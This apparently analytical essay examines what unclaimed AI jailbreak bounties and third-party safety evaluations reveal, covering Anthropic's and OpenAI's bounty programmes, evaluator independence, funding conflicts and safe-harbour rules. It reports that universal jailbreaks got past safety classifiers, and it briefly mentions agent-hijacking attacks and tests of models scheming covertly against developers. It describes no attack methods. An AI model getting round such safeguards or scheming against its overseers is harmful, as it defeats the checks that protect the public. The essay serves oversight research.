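If c is larger than pλB, he doesn't search. The table uses λ = 0.01 and c = $50. The last column gives the outsider's probability, after the bounty goes unclaimed, that the flaw exists. It assumes the outsider started at 30% and would have heard of any winner.

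| Hunter's belief p | Reward | Hours | Search power s | Outsider's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $25,000 | 41 | 33% | 22% |
| 30% | $250,000 | 271 | 93% | 3% |
| 5% | $25,000 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 5% | $250,000 | 92 | 60% | 15% |

With a belief of 5%, the hunter needs a reward of more than $100,000 before he starts searching. An unclaimed $25,000 reward may therefore show only that hunters expected to find nothing. Their pessimism might rest on knowledge of the system, but it is not the result of a search.

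Doubt about payment also greatly reduces the time a hunter plans to spend. If the hunter who believes p = 30% expects the developer to accept only 70% of valid findings, a $25,000 reward is worth $17,500 to him, and he plans five hours of work instead of 41.

Many bounties pay only the first finder, which limits what a crowd adds. Suppose ten identical hunters race for the $25,000. An hour of work can win the prize only if nobody has won it yet, and that becomes less likely as their combined hours grow. They stop when those hours reach about 41, the same total at which a lone hunter would stop. A crowd helps mainly because its members differ. One may know a method the others lack, value their time at less than $50 an hour, or be convinced that the flaw is there.

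### Reading security from a price

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring a system's security by what people charge for a flaw in it. It defines the system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. Payments for flaws can set both an upper and a lower bound on this cost. If a tester sells a working exploit for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $20,000. To set a lower bound, the developer offers a reward for every separate vulnerability, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would have come forward, so the developer can claim that the cost to break is at least the reward. RSA, the encryption company, had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the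 keys of its system.

A reward that starts too high overpays for easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the offer over time. The hunter who can find a flaw at the lowest cost can't wait long for a higher reward, because the hunter with the next lowest cost would claim it first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treats this scheme as an auction and uses auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to attack.

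An unclaimed reward can exceed the true cost to break a system, and so fail as a lower bound, because hunters don't know whether a flaw exists. With the numbers above, someone who knew that the flaw existed would need 100 hours on average to find it, or $5,000 of his time. But a hunter who gives the flaw a 30% chance of existing won't start for less than about $16,700. An unclaimed reward of $15,000 would then suggest a cost to break three times the true one. If hunters put the chance at 5%, the measure could overstate the cost by a factor of twenty. An attacker with better reasons to believe in the flaw would start searching for a smaller payoff.

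The method also fits AI models less well than ordinary software. Developers can often fix a software bug completely, but experts still regularly get harmful behaviour out of frontier models, so the reports may never stop. And a price deters only attackers who value success at less than that. A lower bound of $50,000 is reassuring if the attacker is a thief who hopes to make $10,000, but much less so if it is a group that wants a weapon.

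### Two searches of the same kind of safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. An invited group of red teamers, and then a group open to the public, looked for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field.

The invited bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) ran for about two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants and counted 183 of them as active. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many it answered. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90%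 interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and participants' own accounts of their time, and acknowledge that it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required detail similar to an unprotected model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

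One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the researchers did not count it because they traced it to an error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, not in the classifiers themselves. An attacker could still have exploited that error. The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the null result applied to a system that Anthropic could not have sold in that form.

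The blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did reward partial success and paid out $95,000 in total, which partly answers his objection. But the objection still holds for anyone who read only the headline result.

Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so the challenge would have produced another null result if it had closed then. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

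The second search was no longer than the first, and its prize was not obviously larger. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners $55,000 in total. But anyone could take part, and participants got quick feedback from an automated grader, whereas most of the invited hunters got one retry after learning which answers had counted. Anthropic points out that real attackers have no such grader, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week when it would normally have responded to attacks. The questions were also different, and the classifiers probably were too, since Anthropic had by then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests.

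So much changed at once that nobody can say which change produced the success, and it may have been luck. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, because it rests on a single event. At that rate, the invited hunters' 4,720 hours would give a search power of 72%, so they would have missed such a flaw 28% of the time. An outsider who was 95% sure beforehand that a universal jailbreak existed should still have been 84% sure after the invited bounty found none.

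The invited hunters earned about $20 for each estimated hour, and the public participants about $15. Many had started before there was any prize, so curiosity and reputation must have motivated much of the search. The size of a reward is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the hours. Sharma and colleagues still thought money mattered, and warned that hunters might find stronger attacks with enough incentive.

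Anthropic has since used both bounty hunters and commissioned teams. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the next generation of the system, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne's hunters, the British and American government testers, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

### What developers offered in 2025 and 2026

Most later bounties for dangerous biological knowledge were private. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited hunters to attack classifiers before their release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers its most advanced public model and has no closing date. Participants get free access to the model, so each hour of searching costs them less.

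OpenAI ran a series of such contests. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contests into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward. In the hunter's example with p = 30%, doubling the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 raises the planned search from 41 hours to 110, and search power from 33% to 67%.

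OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as attacks that take control of a user's AI agent. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers, May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited hunters | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invited hunters | All prompts, answers and findings |
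| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invited hunters | All prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic, continuing programme, March 2026 | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Everything except the programme's existence and one's own participation |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty, March 2026 | $7,500 | Public, but jailbreaks excluded | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted applicants and invited hunters | All prompts, answers and findings |
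| OpenAI, continuing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |

Outsiders can calculate almost nothing from the announcements. When Anthropic closed its May 2025 bounty, it said that participants would move to a new one for Claude Opus 4, but not whether anyone had won. OpenAI announced the larger reward without giving the results of earlier rounds. Under Schechter's scheme, a rising price suggests that nobody had sold a flaw at the old one, but OpenAI may equally have paid out and wanted more reports, or raised the reward because the new model was more dangerous. Companies sometimes disclose more about the results of conventional security bounties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's separate security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023.

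### Flaws that hunters miss, withhold or cannot publish

A bounty hunter wants to report a finding, but the report goes only to the developer. If the developer announces neither wins nor failures, the outsider's reporting probability r is zero, and hearing nothing leaves his estimate at 30%.

Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its express consent, even after it has fixed the problem. There is good reason to keep a working method secret when it could help someone obtain information about biological weapons, but that reason does not apply to the number of participants, their hours or the number of prizes paid. Anthropic published all of these in 2025, so a developer can keep the method confidential and still give outsiders the figures they need.

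Prize rules can also exclude flaws that matter. OpenAI accepts an attack that takes control of someone else's agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten tries would not qualify, although an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The same programme excludes jailbreaks, leaving them to the private campaigns. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, so a careful hunter has a reason to discount the $35,000.

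Disputes about what counts as a finding are hard for an outsider to judge. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the safeguards had lasted only days. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reported the company's reply that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic later said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

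Anthropic then opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The scale combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A common scale would let outsiders ask how severe a flaw an unclaimed bounty was offered for. But on the draft scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a low score could partly reflect the developer's secrecy terms.

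Some hunters may be able to sell a flaw for more than the bounty. Schechter's lower bound assumes that the developer outbids criminals. He would also let hunters report anonymously, so that a middleman could buy a flaw cheaply and resell it to the developer. The AI programmes require applications and signed agreements, which exclude such middlemen. These requirements may also exclude hunters who want to stay anonymous, and those hunters can still sell elsewhere.

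### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

People who search without an invitation choose their own questions and usually have no contract with the developer beyond its terms of service. Their silence would be valuable evidence if they felt free to search and publish, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many do not. They found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of this research, and they knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account.

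Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In the United States, a developer could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A study of whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

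The evidence that these risks deter people is mostly informal. Longpre et al. drew on conversations with colleagues, which they note leave out anyone already deterred. They also warn that researchers might choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, which would weaken a search without stopping it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the policy specialist Harley Geiger said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection.

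The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose has a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and waives any terms of service that would forbid their work. In the technical part, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It also promises an independent review of applications and a way to appeal suspensions. Researchers must report flaws promptly, respect privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

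Developers have reason to be cautious, because someone who asks for weapons information to test a safeguard looks much like someone who wants the weapon in the company's logs. A blanket exemption from bans would protect both until somebody investigated. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling them apart is the main difficulty. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that researchers be able to appeal after a suspension. Vetting guards better against misuse, but it excludes people without connections, and a developer could choose only friendly partners. Appeals let anyone start, but the work stops while a suspended researcher waits for a decision.

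The other concern is early publication. In its disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks to coordinate the timing so that publication does not harm customers and others.

Industry has adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI widened its own protection to include academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for its customers in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party sues. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne makes its money from companies that want such testing, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting the standard.

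A safe harbour would not pay anyone to search, and it mostly helps after release. If its rules delay publication by 90 days, a lack of published findings in the first three months is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, however many people are searching, because some of them may have found something they cannot yet publish.

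## Outside evaluators whom the developer chooses, pays or can drop

Unlike a bounty hunter, a third-party evaluator usually has to report to someone even if it finds nothing. Its finding of nothing is easier to weigh than an unclaimed bounty because a named team worked for a known period. But the developer normally picks the team, may pay it, and decides whether to invite it back.

### Fees, repeat work and access

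A flat fee, paid whatever the result, gives an evaluator little reason to hide a finding. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has more reason to hide a finding, because the developer can make the next contract depend on the last report without putting that condition in writing.

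An evaluator that charges nothing can still want the developer to choose it again, so a ban on fees would not reduce its incentive to avoid damaging findings. Suppose it values its continuing work with a developer at $5 million, counting the reports it could publish and the donors and staff those reports would attract. If a damaging finding makes the developer ten percentage points more likely to end the relationship, the finding costs the evaluator $500,000 on average.

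Evaluators also need access to models for work unrelated to the current test. METR, which takes no fees, lists 22 risk assessments on its website between March 2023 and September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with a company. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Every listed assessment of an American developer's model therefore had that developer's cooperation. Barnes has written that several companies also give METR free access for research when no evaluation is under way. A developer annoyed by a finding could delay unrelated projects by withdrawing this access.

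Under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four embedded assessors, the assessors may be writing up their first findings while OpenAI decides how much to show them next. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Transluce, a research lab that will examine the company's alignment tests, intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The promise is probably sincere, and better access would make the assessors better able to find problems. But METR has acknowledged in another case that its working relationships affected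 the drafting of a report.

Dropping an evaluator can hurt the developer too. If OpenAI stopped working with METR after a bad report, journalists would ask why, and so would politicians who had heard the company promise outside testing. The prospect of those questions protects a well-known evaluator that has announced its work, but does little for a small firm with a confidential contract.

### Showing one null out of three

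Suppose each evaluator has a 0.8 probability of finding and reporting a real danger. If a developer hires one evaluator and has to publish the result, a dangerous model gets a null result 20% of the time. If the developer hires three evaluators, whose chances of success are independent, and can publish whichever report it likes, it has a null result to publish 49% of the time, because all three find the danger only 51% of the time (0.8³). If it has to publish all three reports, they are all null only 0.8% of the time. The last column starts from the usual prior of 30%.

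| Arrangement | Chance of this outcome if the danger is real | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, result published | 20% | 8% |
| Three evaluators, one null shown | 49% | 17% |
| Three evaluators, three nulls published | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Hiring more evaluators can therefore make a published null much stronger or much weaker evidence. A reader who sees one report and doesn't know about the other two will put the chance of danger at 8% when it should be 17%. If the developer could choose which of ten evaluators' reports to publish, it could show a null 89% of the time even when the danger was real, so the null would tell the reader almost nothing.

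The 0.8% figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the methods all three evaluators use cannot detect a given flaw, and that each evaluator still finds 80% of flaws overall. All three then find nothing about 10% of the time when the danger is real, and the probability of danger after three such results is 4%. Evaluators share tools and sometimes build them for each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists METR among its clients for work on a software engineering benchmark.

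A developer can benefit from selection without suppressing a finished report. It could extend only the projects whose early results look favorable, or return next year to the evaluator that found least. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies "shopping for favorable auditors". At a minimum, an outsider needs to know how many evaluators began work, including any that never published.

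Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. A company has good reason to vet people before showing them unreleased models, but it can use the same veto to keep out a researcher known for finding problems, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason was behind a rejection.

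### Biasing a field without corrupting anyone

The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in "Experimentation by Industrial Selection" (2017) that a funder can bias a whole research community even if every member stays honest and nobody changes their mind for pay. This requires only that researchers use different methods and that some of those methods favour the funder's product. The funder then supports the researchers who already use those methods. With more money they produce more results, their results carry more weight, and other researchers follow them.

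Their historical case is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Researchers could judge such a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats or by whether patients lived longer. Suppression was quicker to measure, and the drugs did well on it. When a large trial counted deaths in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The researchers who had relied on suppression could have been sincere.

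The same thing could happen to AI evaluators through contract renewals alone. Suppose half of the available evaluators use methods that find 80% of real dangers, the other half use methods that find 20%, and all of them report everything they find. A developer sometimes replaces an evaluator after an adverse finding, but never after a null result, and picks each replacement at random. The evaluators with weak methods produce a quarter as many adverse findings, so they last four times as long and eventually do 80% of the work. The average chance of finding a real danger drops from 50% to 32%. The probability of danger after a null result is then 23%, compared with 18% if the evaluator had been drawn at random. Replacing evaluators after one in ten adverse findings, rather than after every one, slows the shift but leads to the same end result.

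Even strong evidence of an evaluator's integrity does not rule out the bias, because the bias does not come from a lack of integrity. An outsider would instead need to know how the evaluator got the job and how often its methods find flaws that are known to exist.

The model does not account for a developer that wants to learn the truth. A company that fears a scandal may hire the strictest testers it can find, and OpenAI's choices in November do not look like a search for weak ones. thezvi, who criticised the terms of the agreements, still called the assessors credible. The bias is also smaller where everyone can see which methods work, because an evaluator who uses a lenient one loses some reputation. AI red teaming has no agreed methods, so it has little of this protection.

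### Hired experts, sponsored trials and emissions tests

No one has run an experiment in which AI developers hire evaluators at random. The closest is a study of forensic experts by Daniel Murrie and colleagues, "Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?" (2013). The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led each to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. They assigned the sides at random, so the experts' earlier opinions cannot explain why the two groups' scores differed.

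Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. On a psychopathy checklist, which required more subjective judgement, the gap reached about 0.85 standard deviations for some offenders. On a more mechanical instrument, it was at most about half that. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

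This affects the reporting probability r, because an evaluator has to judge whether a model's odd behaviour is serious enough to report. If neutral evaluators would report 80% of real findings as serious, a client's influence that lowered their severity scores by half of the largest gap in the experiment would reduce that to 66%. The shift may not be this large for AI, because courts set experts up as opponents, while an evaluator at a nonprofit may feel that he works for the public, whoever gave him access. But the experiment does show that people trained to be objective can start to favour a client after very little contact, without threats or bonuses. The effect was weaker on the mechanical instrument, which suggests that deciding before the test what will count as a finding would partly remedy this.

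Medicine has far more data but no random assignment. The 2017 update of a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, "Industry sponsorship and research outcome", drew on 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by their source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results for effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of other studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the gap, because sponsored studies looked about as rigorous as the rest and did better on blinding.

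Some of the gap may be harmless, since companies might sponsor trials mainly of treatments that are likely to work. The choice of comparison also matters, because a drug looks better against a weak rival or a poor dose. An AI evaluator that designs its own tests has more freedom than a researcher running a company's trial. A red team's finding of nothing is also more like a finding that a drug has no side effects than a finding that it works. The review could combine only four papers on side effects. Its estimate was 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is consistent with anything from a large bias to none. The result that applies best to AI evaluators is that the conclusions of sponsored papers agreed less often with their results, which is a reason to read an evaluator's tables before its summary.

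In the third study, "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. A driver whose car failed could go to another garage next time. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study is observational, and areas with many garages could differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if garages tried to keep customers by passing cars that should have failed.

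Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous autonomy or the ability to help with biological weapons, so a developer's threat to switch evaluators is weaker than a driver's threat to switch emissions-testing garages. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly without loss of quality. The emissions study suggests that this growth would make strict evaluators easier to replace if developers could still choose who tests their models.

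New York limited what garages could charge, so they competed on other things drivers wanted, including leniency. Evaluators that work for free are in a similar position. They cannot compete on price, but they can compete on speed, discretion and how comfortable the developer finds their reports.

### Who pays the evaluators now

METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. It takes only what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers, has nearly the same policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six firms,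 including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its head, Miles Brundage, said that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of DeepMind.

Free credits are easier to defend than cash, since an evaluator must run a model to test it and should not have to pay the developer to do so. The credits become a larger benefit when staff use them for unrelated research or everyday programming.

Other evaluators do commissioned work for developers. Epoch AI lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Apollo Research, which looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should follow the example of larger, established industries and describes the organization's own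 conflict-of-interest policy.

Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, sells tools for examining the inside of models. thezvi thought its assignment looked much like contract work, since its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of its independence, but a start-up has a reason to please a client that might buy it, and no rule about fees would address that.

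On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its expertise includes red teaming and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

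Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* describes a joint business group, announced the previous December, that was to train around 30,000 professionals. Anthropic also announced a product, developed with Accenture, that makes its programming tool Claude Code central to how large companies build software. Accenture therefore makes money when companies trust Claude, and a finding that Claude is dangerous could hurt its sales.

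The fee is probably the smaller concern. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the yearly payment would be about 0.3% of its revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, although the loss might be much harder for the people at Faculty who do the evaluating. Accenture also has a reason to be strict, because its clients would blame it if it vouched for a model that later damaged their systems. That reason is stronger for flaws that would show up in an ordinary office than for rare dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which might never affect an Accenture client.

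On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need to be independent. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no reward should depend on what the evaluators find. As far as outsiders know, Accenture meets the condition about rewards, but it is hard to see how it meets the one about other business.

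Anthropic has since added evaluators with different ties. In October it gave six METR employees office space and company hardware to go with their employee-like access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It is also working with SecureBio. Having different evaluators is useful if their reports appear separately, because findings of nothing from METR and Accenture would be unlikely to share the same bias.

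### Who may hold shares

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator with $2 million in shares has the same reason to dread a delayed launch as an employee with the same stake. Barnes has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to limit any conflict, real or perceived, with METR's work. She had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she has since had legal advice that it is probably unenforceable. A rule against holding equity does not address such obligations, which former employees can bring with them.

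An evaluator's donors may also own shares in the developer. METR refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies and donations made at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, alleged that Anthropic shares given away by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, wrote that the shares did not go there. METR's published list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out.

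Suppose the allegation were true. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. If a damaging report took 1% off that value, the stake would lose about $77 million, slightly more than the $71 million in new commitments that METR had announced over six months. That is a large financial interest, but it belongs to a foundation that gives its money away. It would influence METR's testers only if a donor would cut its support after a bad report, or if the testers believed it would. An outsider might reasonably lower r a little because of it, but much less than if the testers held the shares themselves.

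Strict rules on share ownership also make evaluators less able to find flaws, because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in its developers. Requiring experts to sell their shares before they evaluate keeps most of this expertise available, but barring anyone who has ever owned shares would exclude a good deal of it.

### Testers who would gain from a finding

Some testers would rather find a problem, such as a rival developer who could win customers or a campaigner for stricter laws who could win an argument. Comparing two hypothetical testers can show how much more their null results should count, and how much less their alarms should. The first hopes for a null result, reports half of the real dangers, and raises a false alarm on 2% of acceptable models. The second hopes for a finding, reports 90% of the real dangers, and raises a false alarm on 30% of acceptable models. As before,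 the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 30%.

| Tester | Probability of danger after a null | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hopes for a null | 18% | 91% |
| Hopes for a finding | 6% | 56% |

Critics' null results are harder to come by than their warnings, because a critic who finds nothing may keep looking or switch to another model without reporting it. The outsider gets the benefit of the 6% only if the critic announced the test beforehand or had to publish the result.

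OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's already released models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the findings. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among instructions well but were less good at resisting jailbreaks. Claude 4's results on scheming were very good or very poor, depending on the test.

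Anthropic's praise for o3 is the most persuasive of these results because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. It would be more persuasive if OpenAI had not also been testing Anthropic's models. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to be polite, and both gained from making the industry look able to check itself. Each published criticisms of the other, which suggests that politeness did not fully determine what they reported. But if they expected to repeat the exercise, they would depend on each other's goodwill much as an ordinary evaluator depends on a client's.

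In "Advocates" (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why a partisan may search harder than a neutral investigator. Suppose one person must look for evidence both for and against a decision, and his reward depends on what is decided. Once he has found evidence on one side, evidence on the other would cancel it and leave matters as they were, so he has little reason to keep looking. Employing two people and rewarding each for supporting one side can be cheaper. Each then has a reason to keep searching and to expose what the other has left out.

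The staff who want to ship a model and the managers who promised a date already advocate for its launch. By this argument, an outside team rewarded for finding danger would restore some balance, whereas a neutral team might stop early. But advocates hide evidence that doesn't suit them, so the arrangement works only if both sides see the same material and the person who decides can follow the dispute. An outsider who reads only the two sides' press releases would be worse off than the judge in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A safety team rewarded for finding danger may also exaggerate how often a failure occurs, so the developer's engineers need access to the raw records to respond.

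### Whether evaluators lend developers a good name

Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence argue that evaluators help developers even when every report is accurate. Developers can point to well-known testers as partners, and the public takes the evaluators' calm as a sign that nothing urgent is wrong. The campaigners also say that outside evaluation shifts the burden of proof, because a company may go ahead unless someone else shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. They add that evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people, who are often friends.

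Evaluators reply that they have never claimed to certify anything. METR has said its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits, and the AI Security Institute has said it does not aim to declare any system safe. Their defenders also argue that new laws will need people who can run these tests, and that skill in testing frontier models takes years to build. They defend the overlap in staff by pointing out that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, because no one else understands it.

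The disagreement is partly about how people interpret a null result. Suppose the search and the reporting together would reveal a real danger 40% of the time, but the evaluator's reputation leads readers to assume 90%. They will put the probability of danger at 4% when it should be 20%. The evaluator has made them too confident even if every sentence in its report is true, and most of them will not see a list of limitations on page 30. If readers instead use the correct 40%, the null result gives them a little information, which is better than having only the developer's word.

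Even if everyone read an evaluator's findings correctly, the complaint about the burden of proof would remain, because it concerns who should have to show what before a release. An evaluator can't settle that question. It can refuse to take part, but the developer could then turn to someone less careful, leaving the work to the evaluators who object least. A refusal has more effect when the evaluator is hard to replace and publicly explains why it declined.

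## Who sets the scope of a test and who can cut the report

An evaluator can be honest, skilled and secure in its funding and still publish a finding of nothing that misleads people. Before it starts, it signs an agreement with the developer on what it may examine and publish. A narrow scope lowers search power, s, because the evaluator may never look where the danger is. If the agreement lets the developer cut the report, the reporting probability, r, is also lower, because the developer can remove what the evaluator found.

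### An honest test of half the question

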